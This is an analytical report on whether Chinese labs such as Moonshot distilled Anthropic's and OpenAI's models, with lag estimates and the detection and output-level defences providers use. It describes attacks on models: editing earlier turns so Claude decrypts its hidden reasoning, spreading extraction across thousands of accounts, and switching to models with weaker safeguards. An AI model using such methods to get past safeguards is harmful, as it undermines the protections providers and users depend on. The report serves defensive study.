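Anthropic attributed most of the traffic it counted to Alibaba, but the best Chinese model that summer came from Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Within a week of the announcement, a White House adviser accused the company of stealing from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. K3 came close to Fable 5 on many tests, so it is a good case for examining whether distillation explains how Chinese laboratories keep up.

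### K3's design and scores

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Most belong to 896 sub-networks called experts. Only 16 experts process any given token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is smaller, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, did not compete as a cheaper substitute for US models.

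Moonshot did not disclose its training data or methods at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, but a 47-page technical report followed. According to genaiassembling's summary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into K3. For RL and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which a model can run code. By Moonshot's own account, K3 is therefore a distilled model, but building the teachers in-house doesn't settle where their first example answers came from.

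Moonshot AI admitted in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins for K3 over Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Some of those wins need a caveat. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42.0% to Fable 5's 35.0%, but safeguards had interrupted Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks. Anthropic sends requests blocked by those safeguards to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

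Combined indexes give a fairer comparison. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored 57.1, according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Opus 4.8 55.7. The other widely used index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. It assumes that a model $m$ with capability $c_m$ will score, on benchmark $b$, about

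$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

Here $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%, and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting all models and benchmarks together puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks.

K3 is about five points behind Fable 5 on the ECI in two comparisons. SCSP gives scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Soon after K3's launch, scaling01 calculated a preliminary 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, and used 160 for Fable 5. The two sets of scores differ partly because the scale shifts when Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 152.0 to 153.7 between two versions.

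K3's abilities were also uneven. It led a ranking of how well models build web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### The accusation about Fable 5

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the accusation on 22 July. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they gave no amount or dates.

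*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a joking reply on X from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee who was not speaking officially for the company. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Lambert also thinks that, given the timeline, Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, although it could help later models.

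Xian left out three days in June when Fable 5 was available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June and suspended it for everyone on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls on it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | 161 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | 91 |
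| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 | 49 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | 34 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 | 0 |

Moonshot therefore had about 18 days in which it could have queried Fable 5, including the 15 days right before the launch. It is unlikely to have started earlier with Mythos Preview, a related model that had been available to selected organisations since April, because Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil that model.

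### What Moonshot could have done in 18 days

Xian is right that Moonshot could not have pretrained K3 in that time. Suppose it used 30 trillion tokens and 10,000 chips, each running at the speed DeepSeek reached when it trained V3. Then pretraining took

$$\frac{6 \times (104 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12})}{10{,}000 \times (3.3 \times 10^{14})} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

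or about 66 days. But the agencies' claim doesn't require Moonshot to have done all this after Fable 5 came out. It could have added Fable 5's answers to a model that was nearly finished.

Moonshot could easily have collected enough answers. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it between May and July average about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 4.5 million answers in 18 days if it had sent every request to Fable 5. Even 1% of those answers would be 45 times as many examples as the s1 team used.

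Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would have been quick too. Training K3 on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset, takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips could do that in less than half a day.

Reinforcement learning and testing, which come after SFT, are the main obstacles. For Olmo 3, a far smaller model, just extending the best RL run took 21 days. Moonshot also had to finish K3 early enough to test it before 16 July. The tests included programming tasks that gave each model up to 24 hours, and one benchmark that Moonshot ran three times. Moonshot therefore probably had little more than a week after 1 July for any training on new Fable 5 data.

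Within those limits, a late addition could have changed some things:

- K3's style, such as how it lays out an answer or reports on its work.
- Its habits in particular tools, if Moonshot had transcripts of Fable 5 using them.
- A narrow skill at which K3 was failing almost every time, since a few thousand good examples can go a long way there.

The easiest place to add such examples would have been the last step, when Moonshot was combining its nine teachers into one model.

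Adding Fable 5's answers late in training could not have changed K3's architecture, the knowledge it gained in pretraining, or most of its RL. It could also have made K3 worse, as further SFT on another model's traces did in the Olmo 3 project. Pairing these answers with worse ones might have avoided this, but Moonshot would still have needed time to find a mixture that improved K3 without damaging what it already did well.

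Moonshot may have trained K3 on some Fable 5 data, but that data is unlikely to explain K3's general ability. Some queries to Fable 5 also had an innocent purpose, which was benchmarking. Moonshot's launch post compares the two models on many benchmarks, including one of Moonshot's own, and says that a third party ran Fable 5 for at least one set of tests.

### Opus as the likelier teacher

Anthropic's September report gives little support to the claim about Fable 5. It says that the campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models, and that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed customer requests to Opus. Only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The report describes attempts on Fable by only one company, Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards.

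The agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models, by contrast, includes no recent Opus models. Apart from Fable 5, the newest model on the list is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025. The agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish, or they may have used "Fable 5" to mean recent Claude models in general.

The timing also fits Opus much better than Fable 5. Opus 4.6 came out more than five months before K3, which was enough time for several rounds of SFT and RL. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Moonshot was extracting Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges during the last months of K3's development. The objection about timing therefore applies only to Fable 5. Training on Claude's outputs may well have improved K3, but nobody has measured by how much.

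### How far behind Chinese models are

If distillation were becoming more effective, the gap between US and Chinese models might be shrinking. Most published estimates show a shorter lag in 2026, but they measure different things. Lag here means the time since US or closed models first reached the trailing model's level.

| Source | Models compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, by ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
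| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, by ECI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | K3 and US models, by ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | K3 and US models, by Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Epoch AI's two averages cover different models and periods, so they do not show that the lag fell from seven months to four. The seven-month figure covers all Chinese models over three years, while the four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country over part of one year. The two groups overlap because the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese.

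The closest match to the seven-month average is scaling01's ECI estimate for K3, which puts it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Trend lines fitted to many models give a slightly longer lag of 6.1 months. The 90% interval for K3 runs from about three months to seven. K3 was therefore probably somewhat closer to US models than the average Chinese model had been, but still within the range Epoch AI had already recorded.

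The gap in points hasn't fallen steadily either. SCSP's approximate readings from Epoch AI's chart put it at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 in November 2025. With K3 it was back to about 5. Points also don't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI compares the average open-weight gap of 8 points in 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

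The lag is much shorter on the Artificial Analysis index, where agentic work and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight, according to scaling01. Chinese laboratories have worked heavily on these abilities.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They report that the time has halved with each era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The trend covers only three eras, and the closed models kept improving while the open ones caught up. They write that K3 may even beat Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but that their colleagues at SemiAnalysis,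 a research firm, still prefer Fable for daily work.

All these figures count from release dates, which probably understates the US lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 puts that model's ECI at about 161, higher than K3's almost five months later. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since OpenAI released GPT-4 a full 218 days after it finished training the model.

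### Other reasons for a small gap

Several causes besides distillation could keep Chinese models close to the frontier, and there is some evidence for each:

- **Chinese research.** Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2. One reason is a new attention design, which replaces three-quarters of the standard attention layers with a type whose cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text.
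- **More computing power.** K3 activates more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese laboratories can rent chips abroad as well as use their own.
- **Tuning to benchmarks.** Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, 24 test vision or agentic work, and none is a demanding test of pure mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by building RL environments that closely resemble the tasks.
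- **Published methods.** K3 uses an attention method and a way of balancing experts that build on DeepSeek's papers. A laboratory that is behind can also see which approaches worked for the leaders.
- **Distillation.** The experiments with known teachers show that it can work, and Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to Moonshot.

A series of gaps can't separate these causes, because it has only one number for each date and all of them push that number the same way. A rough model makes the problem clear. Let a laboratory's effective compute be the product of the compute it uses, $C$, the gain from research, $r$, and the gain from distillation, $d$:

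$$E = C \times r \times d$$

Suppose a new model performs as if its developer had used ten times the effective compute of the previous one. The developer could have achieved this without distillation, through four times the compute and a 2.5-fold gain from research. It could also have achieved the same benchmark scores with twice the compute, a twofold gain from research and a 2.5-fold gain from distillation.

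Moonshot's figure of 2.5 doesn't solve this, because the company attributes it to both the architecture and "refined training and data recipes". Better data could include text from a stronger model.

The timing of progress is just as ambiguous. scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. That could indicate large-scale distillation, but the catch-up doesn't appear on the ECI. A steady lag of several months wouldn't identify the cause either, because a laboratory that copies published ideas also has to wait for the leader and then train its own model.

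### Evidence that could isolate distillation

If Chinese models depend heavily on distillation, scaling01 argues, they should be weak at hacking and at tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because US models often refuse questions on these subjects. GLM-5.2 fits this prediction. Its coding scores were close to those of Opus 4.8, but it only matched Opus 4.5 on simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute built to test hacking.

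But tuning to popular coding benchmarks would produce the same pattern. The test is also weaker because Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Stronger evidence would come from a laboratory that lost access to US models and then slowed down relative to laboratories that had never relied on them. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was too short to provide this, and Opus remained available. Even a longer cutoff would be hard to interpret. Laboratories would still have the answers they had already saved, so any slowdown might not appear until a later model. They could also switch to open-weight teachers, which now include K3 itself.

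The slowdown would also have to be large to be detectable. Moonshot's models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, according to scaling01's trend line. If losing access cut that rate by a quarter, the shortfall would take about eight months to exceed the margin of error in K3's score alone. By then, Moonshot's supply of chips might also have changed.

The clearest evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with the same number of tokens and the same compute. One version would start from example answers written by Claude, and the other from answers written by people or by the laboratory's own models. Both would then need full RL before the comparison, because RL might erase even a large advantage after SFT. Moonshot could do this for K3. Anthropic could run a similar test on an open-weight model, and it already has unpublished results on how much distillation from its models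 helps a student model.

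## Finding and blocking distillation in customer traffic

To refuse to sell to Moonshot, Anthropic needs to know which of its customers are working for Moonshot, but not how much Claude's answers improved Kimi K3. Providers check their customers' identities, look for accounts that behave alike, and scan requests for signs that someone is collecting training data.

### What a provider can check

A customer's location is the simplest thing to check, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but location is easy to fake. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that most of the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts connected through home internet lines and paid with virtual cards.

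Anthropic can also demand proof of identity if an account shows signs of resale, or of a user in a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and ban the account if the customer doesn't provide it. In February, it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people setting up false accounts exploited most often. But some collectors use API keys stolen from real companies, and those companies would pass any such check. In a hacking case from the September report, the thief used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.

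A provider can also watch how much each account uses. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends looking for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and accounts that send requests at the rate of a whole company. These signs would help find a premium subscription shared by a team of developers. They are less useful when a collector spreads its requests over thousands of accounts.

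The table below shows how thinly some campaigns spread their traffic. The first four rows use Anthropic's figures. The last uses OpenAI's figures for a campaign against its own models, reported in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
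| Zhipu's extraction of reasoning, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |

An engineer who uses a coding agent all day might trigger 500 exchanges. Only Alibaba's average is higher, and the accounts in the last three rows look like those of occasional users.

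A provider therefore has to look at accounts together. The DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic described in February shared payment methods and had identical request patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also investigated an account that someone had used to write a grant application for virus research. It had a randomly generated e-mail address, and its operator logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

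Resellers quickly replace banned accounts, so Anthropic tries to trace a whole group of accounts to one organisation before acting. OpenAI also bans linked accounts together. Its post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes using model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of such accounts a week, and the rate rose sharply in the summer.

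Finally, providers run classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on the requests. Anthropic has built some to recognise attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Google said in February that it had detected a similar campaign against Gemini in real time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which Claude judges each conversation right after answering. Claude has already processed the conversation by then, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

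That method screens for harmful requests in general, but a collector's request may be harmless on its own, like Anthropic's example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning.

### Innocent customers outnumber collectors

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when very few customers are guilty. Suppose that 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to collectors. The first number is Anthropic's February count of fraudulent accounts, and the rest of the example is hypothetical. A detector catches 99% of the collectors and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags

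$$0.99 \times 24{,}000 \approx 23{,}800$$

guilty accounts and

$$0.005 \times 9{,}976{,}000 \approx 49{,}900$$

innocent ones. The chance that a flagged account is guilty is therefore

$$\frac{23{,}800}{23{,}800 + 49{,}900} \approx 32\%$$

A provider that banned every flagged account would cut off about two innocent customers for each collector. Catching all of the collectors instead of 99% would hardly change this. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more:

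| Share of innocent accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,760 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 49,880 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 96% |

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its newest classifier for extraction attempts below 0.1%, as reported by 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. But this classifier blocks requests, while the table counts accounts, and a customer who sends many requests has many chances of a false flag. If the chance is 0.1% each time and the errors are independent, then for 1,000 requests the chance of at least one false flag is

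$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

So a flag may justify blocking a request, but it is a poor reason to ban a customer.

Counting flags works better. Under the same assumptions, the chance that this customer gets ten or more false flags is about one in nine million, while a collector who asks for Claude's reasoning in every request would reach ten quickly. In practice the errors won't be independent. For example, a mathematics teacher who always wants full written solutions may set off the classifier repeatedly.

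Counting prompts also fails to catch an account that sends two a day, unless the provider has linked it to others. Once linked, the 4,000 accounts in OpenAI's case count as a single suspect with 16,000 similar prompts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that defences which judge requests in batches could be more effective.

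Links can also be wrong, because honest customers use the same services as resellers. A freelancer abroad who uses a VPN, pays with a virtual card and leaves an agent running all night shows several of the signs above. Asking that customer for identification does less harm than banning them, which is a good reason to respond to a flag with a check.

### Sharing information between companies

A collector can also spread its requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies do this deliberately and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that sell many companies' models through one interface) compare what they see.

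Cloud platforms also sell access to Claude, and the reseller networks that Anthropic found used both these platforms and Anthropic's own API. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

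The operators of the July campaign had found a way to make OpenAI's models reproduce their hidden reasoning, and OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a very similar method on Claude that summer. A quick warning from whichever company noticed first might have shortened the campaign against the other.

### How much got through

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives the clearest published timeline of such a campaign. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July. Activity grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The campaign therefore lasted about four weeks, though most of the users seem to have appeared in the last few days. OpenAI wasn't sure that all the activity was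 connected. It linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no evidence for this.

It is harder to tell how quickly Anthropic finds campaigns, because its September report gives the periods over which it counted exchanges, not the dates when it first noticed the traffic. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released its new model, but by February the campaign had already generated 13 million exchanges.

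Alibaba's case is worse for Anthropic, which had identified the campaign by 10 June but apparently did not stop it. Anthropic's later count of the traffic was more than five times its earlier one, though some of the increase may be older traffic. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic's counts rose after the February disclosure, from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million. At its peak rate, Alibaba alone would have matched the February total for all three companies in less than six days.

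Part of the rise could come from better detection, since a provider can count only the traffic it recognises. If Anthropic had learned to recognise five times as large a share, its count would have risen fivefold without any extra traffic. But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise. DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold, and detection alone could account for that only if Anthropic had missed almost 99% of DeepSeek's traffic in February.

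### The safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, was more encouraging, reporting early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before. Several of the new measures change how Claude's reasoning is handled, so the fall doesn't show how much the bans achieved by themselves.

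Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after starting an attack. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Quick bans raise the price of the data. Suppose a false account costs a reseller $50 to set up and handles 860 exchanges a day, the average at Alibaba's peak. An exchange with 10,000 tokens of output would cost 15 cents at $15 per million tokens. If the account lasts 30 days, the set-up cost adds only about 0.2 cents to each exchange. If it lasts two hours, it handles only about 72 exchanges, and the set-up cost adds about 70 cents to each, which makes the data more than five times as expensive.

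There are two reasons for caution about the fall of 90 to 99 percent. First, Anthropic can measure only the extraction it sees. Suppose companies were collecting 100 units of reasoning, 90 of which were visible to Anthropic. Anthropic then cuts those 90 units by 95 percent, to 4.5, but the companies increase what they collect by hidden routes from 10 units to 30. They now collect 34.5 units in total, so the true fall is about two-thirds.

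Second, the remaining exchanges may still be useful. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, one per cent of Alibaba's 151 million would remain, or about 1.5 million. The s1 team needed only 1,000 examples to improve a model's mathematics, though a laboratory that already has a good reasoning model would probably need far more.

### What the checks cost other people

Anthropic says that turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Each trillion would bring in $15 million at the price used above, or less if many were input tokens. 许 reports that the company admits it has a financial incentive not to block distillers, since defences cost money and distillers are paying customers.

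Customers lose some privacy because a provider has to keep conversations for a while and inspect some of them to find a distillation campaign. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations, and Anthropic reports that state-linked researchers have abused this arrangement. Investigations also expose people who never chose to deal with the provider. For example, Anthropic's September report describes internal documents from a Chinese technology company and a case management system for Chinese police, which both reached Claude through DeepSeek.

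Invisible safeguards against distillation can make it hard for researchers to know which model they are testing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, some of its safeguards against copying were invisible, so users who triggered one had to guess why the answer had changed. Anyone comparing Fable 5 with other models could have measured the effect of a safeguard by mistake. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It had chosen invisible ones to release the model quickly with very few false positives, and it apologised for the choice. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic now visibly redirects requests suspected of distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. This is fairer to customers, but it also lets anyone collecting outputs for distillation see which requests the safeguard has caught.

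The regional ban most affects people in China who only want to use Claude. Many of them buy access from resellers, where their requests make a laboratory's traffic harder to identify and may become training data. So the ban helps sustain the market through which the laboratories reach Claude. Letting individuals in China subscribe would take customers away from the resellers, but it would also give the laboratories many more ordinary accounts to hide among.

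### Not selling access

A provider can avoid most of these problems by not selling its best model to the public. Anthropic has restricted Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected customers and says it has seen no attempts to distil either. False positives are also not a serious problem with so few customers. If a provider has 200 approved customers, its staff can get to know each of them, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of them will make about one mistake.

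The protection is incomplete, because someone could steal an approved customer's key or pay that customer for transcripts. But it is much stronger than what a provider can achieve by searching millions of accounts.

Limiting a model to an approved group is also the most expensive defence, because the company gives up most of the model's revenue. Everyone outside the group has to do without the model, and the protection lasts only until a similar model goes on general sale. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model related to Mythos Preview, about two months after Mythos Preview reached its first outside users.

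A milder option is to sell a model but restrict what it will do in one field. Fable 5's safeguards made Zhipu give up on copying its hacking skills, but Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Restricting one model is therefore much less effective if the same company or a rival still sells another that is nearly as capable.

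## Hiding or altering answers so that they teach less

Screening accounts doesn't catch every collector, so providers also use *output-level defences*, which change the answers themselves. A provider can withhold the model's reasoning, mark the text to recognise it later, or alter the text so that a student model learns less from it.

### Hiding the reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed customers its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The model still reasons at full length before it answers, so summarizing the reasoning doesn't make the answer worse. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says the summaries prevent misuse, and that customers pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't see.

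The customer does receive the full reasoning, but in encrypted form. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends everything back to the API with each new request, including these encrypted "thinking blocks", so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the part of the conversation that came before a block could get Claude to decrypt the block and print the reasoning in it. OpenAI says the July campaign against its models also obtained hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption.

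Anthropic has responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API either rejects the request or drops the block and has Claude answer without it, depending on the developer's choice.

The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. Exempting older accounts presumably makes them worth more to a reseller.

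Anthropic has also limited which models and accounts can use a block. Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. This stops a collector from using a weaker model to reveal a stronger one's reasoning. On several of the newest models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a collector who loses an account can't continue its saved transcripts from an unlinked one.

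These rules also create work for honest developers. Many programs rewrite early turns to shorten a long conversation, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through, and these programs may now need changes. Dropping the blocks avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that doing so can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for.

OpenAI has taken similar steps. Its API discards earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages before it, and classifiers look for reasoning hidden in the instructions a model sends to outside tools (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

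If those rates held outside the laboratory, a collector who wanted 1,000 traces would need about 1,850 attempts on the older model and about 500,000, or 270 times as many, on the newer one. Each failed attempt would also give the provider another chance to notice the account. But the rates apply only to the methods OpenAI tested, and collectors will look for others.

### What a student learns from a summary

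Even if nobody can extract the full reasoning, a collector still has the summary and the answer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on text from three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Student's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% |
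| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% |

Summaries improved the student less than fuller traces did, but they still helped. The same student reached about 57% when it trained on the full traces of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which anyone can download. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on worked steps of any kind, and this student gained nothing from the commercial models that it couldn't have gained from a free one. A stronger student working on harder problems might benefit more from a commercial teacher.

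Javaheri and colleagues asked whether a summary can replace the full trace if the student goes on to reinforcement learning (RL), as a serious laboratory's model would. They had a small open model expand summaries into full-length reasoning, which didn't have to match the original trace, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the result. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), this student did worse than one trained on the teacher's real traces. After RL, the two students scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests.

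The first teacher was an open model whose real traces were available for comparison. The team then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini and got much the same result. It obtained their full traces with an extraction method it had disclosed to the companies. Summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6 also helped, but the team had no full traces to compare them with because Google had already blocked the extraction method.

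RL can close such a gap because it needs only occasional successes. If a defence halves a student's success rate on a problem from 40% to 20%, a group of 16 attempts will still contain at least one correct answer about 97% of the time. The defence would have to push the success rate close to zero to stop the student from learning from that problem. Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation particularly improved a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, which RL builds on.

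OpenAI reached a less worrying conclusion about summaries after experiments with coding and defensive security work. Students trained on exact traces beat those trained on high-level summaries, even after SFT and a light round of RL. O'Shei's account gives no scores. Both results could be right, since the Oxford-led team expanded its summaries before training on them, may have used more RL than OpenAI did, and tested only mathematics. The Oxford-led team's students had at most 3 billion parameters, so its experiment doesn't show how much a frontier laboratory would lose by working from summaries.

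Such a laboratory may already be doing something similar. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot had tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning traces. A laboratory that sees only summaries has to reconstruct the traces, which makes the data more expensive, but expanding the summaries takes little compute compared with the RL that follows.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It may let the provider show afterwards where the text came from, but it doesn't stop a student model from learning from that text.

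In a well-known scheme from 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens at each step. The model then chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a fraction $g$ of the vocabulary is favoured and $k$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are favoured ones, the test score is

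$$z = \frac{k - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

Ordinary text should score near zero. With $g = 0.5$, a 200-token text containing 130 favoured tokens scores about 4.2. Ordinary text would score that high by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

A student trained on watermarked text may pick up the same preference, in a weaker form. Suppose the student chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. Reaching the same score then takes about 45,000 tokens of its output, which are easy to collect if its developer has released the weights or sells access.

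That would be better evidence of training than anything the companies have published so far, because counts of exchanges show only what a laboratory collected. It still wouldn't show how the laboratory got the text. A model trained on web pages full of another model's watermarked answers could pick up the pattern even if its developer hadn't deliberately collected those answers, and DeepSeek has said that V3's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. A provider could reduce this doubt by using a separate watermark key for suspected accounts, whose answers are less likely to be widely posted online.

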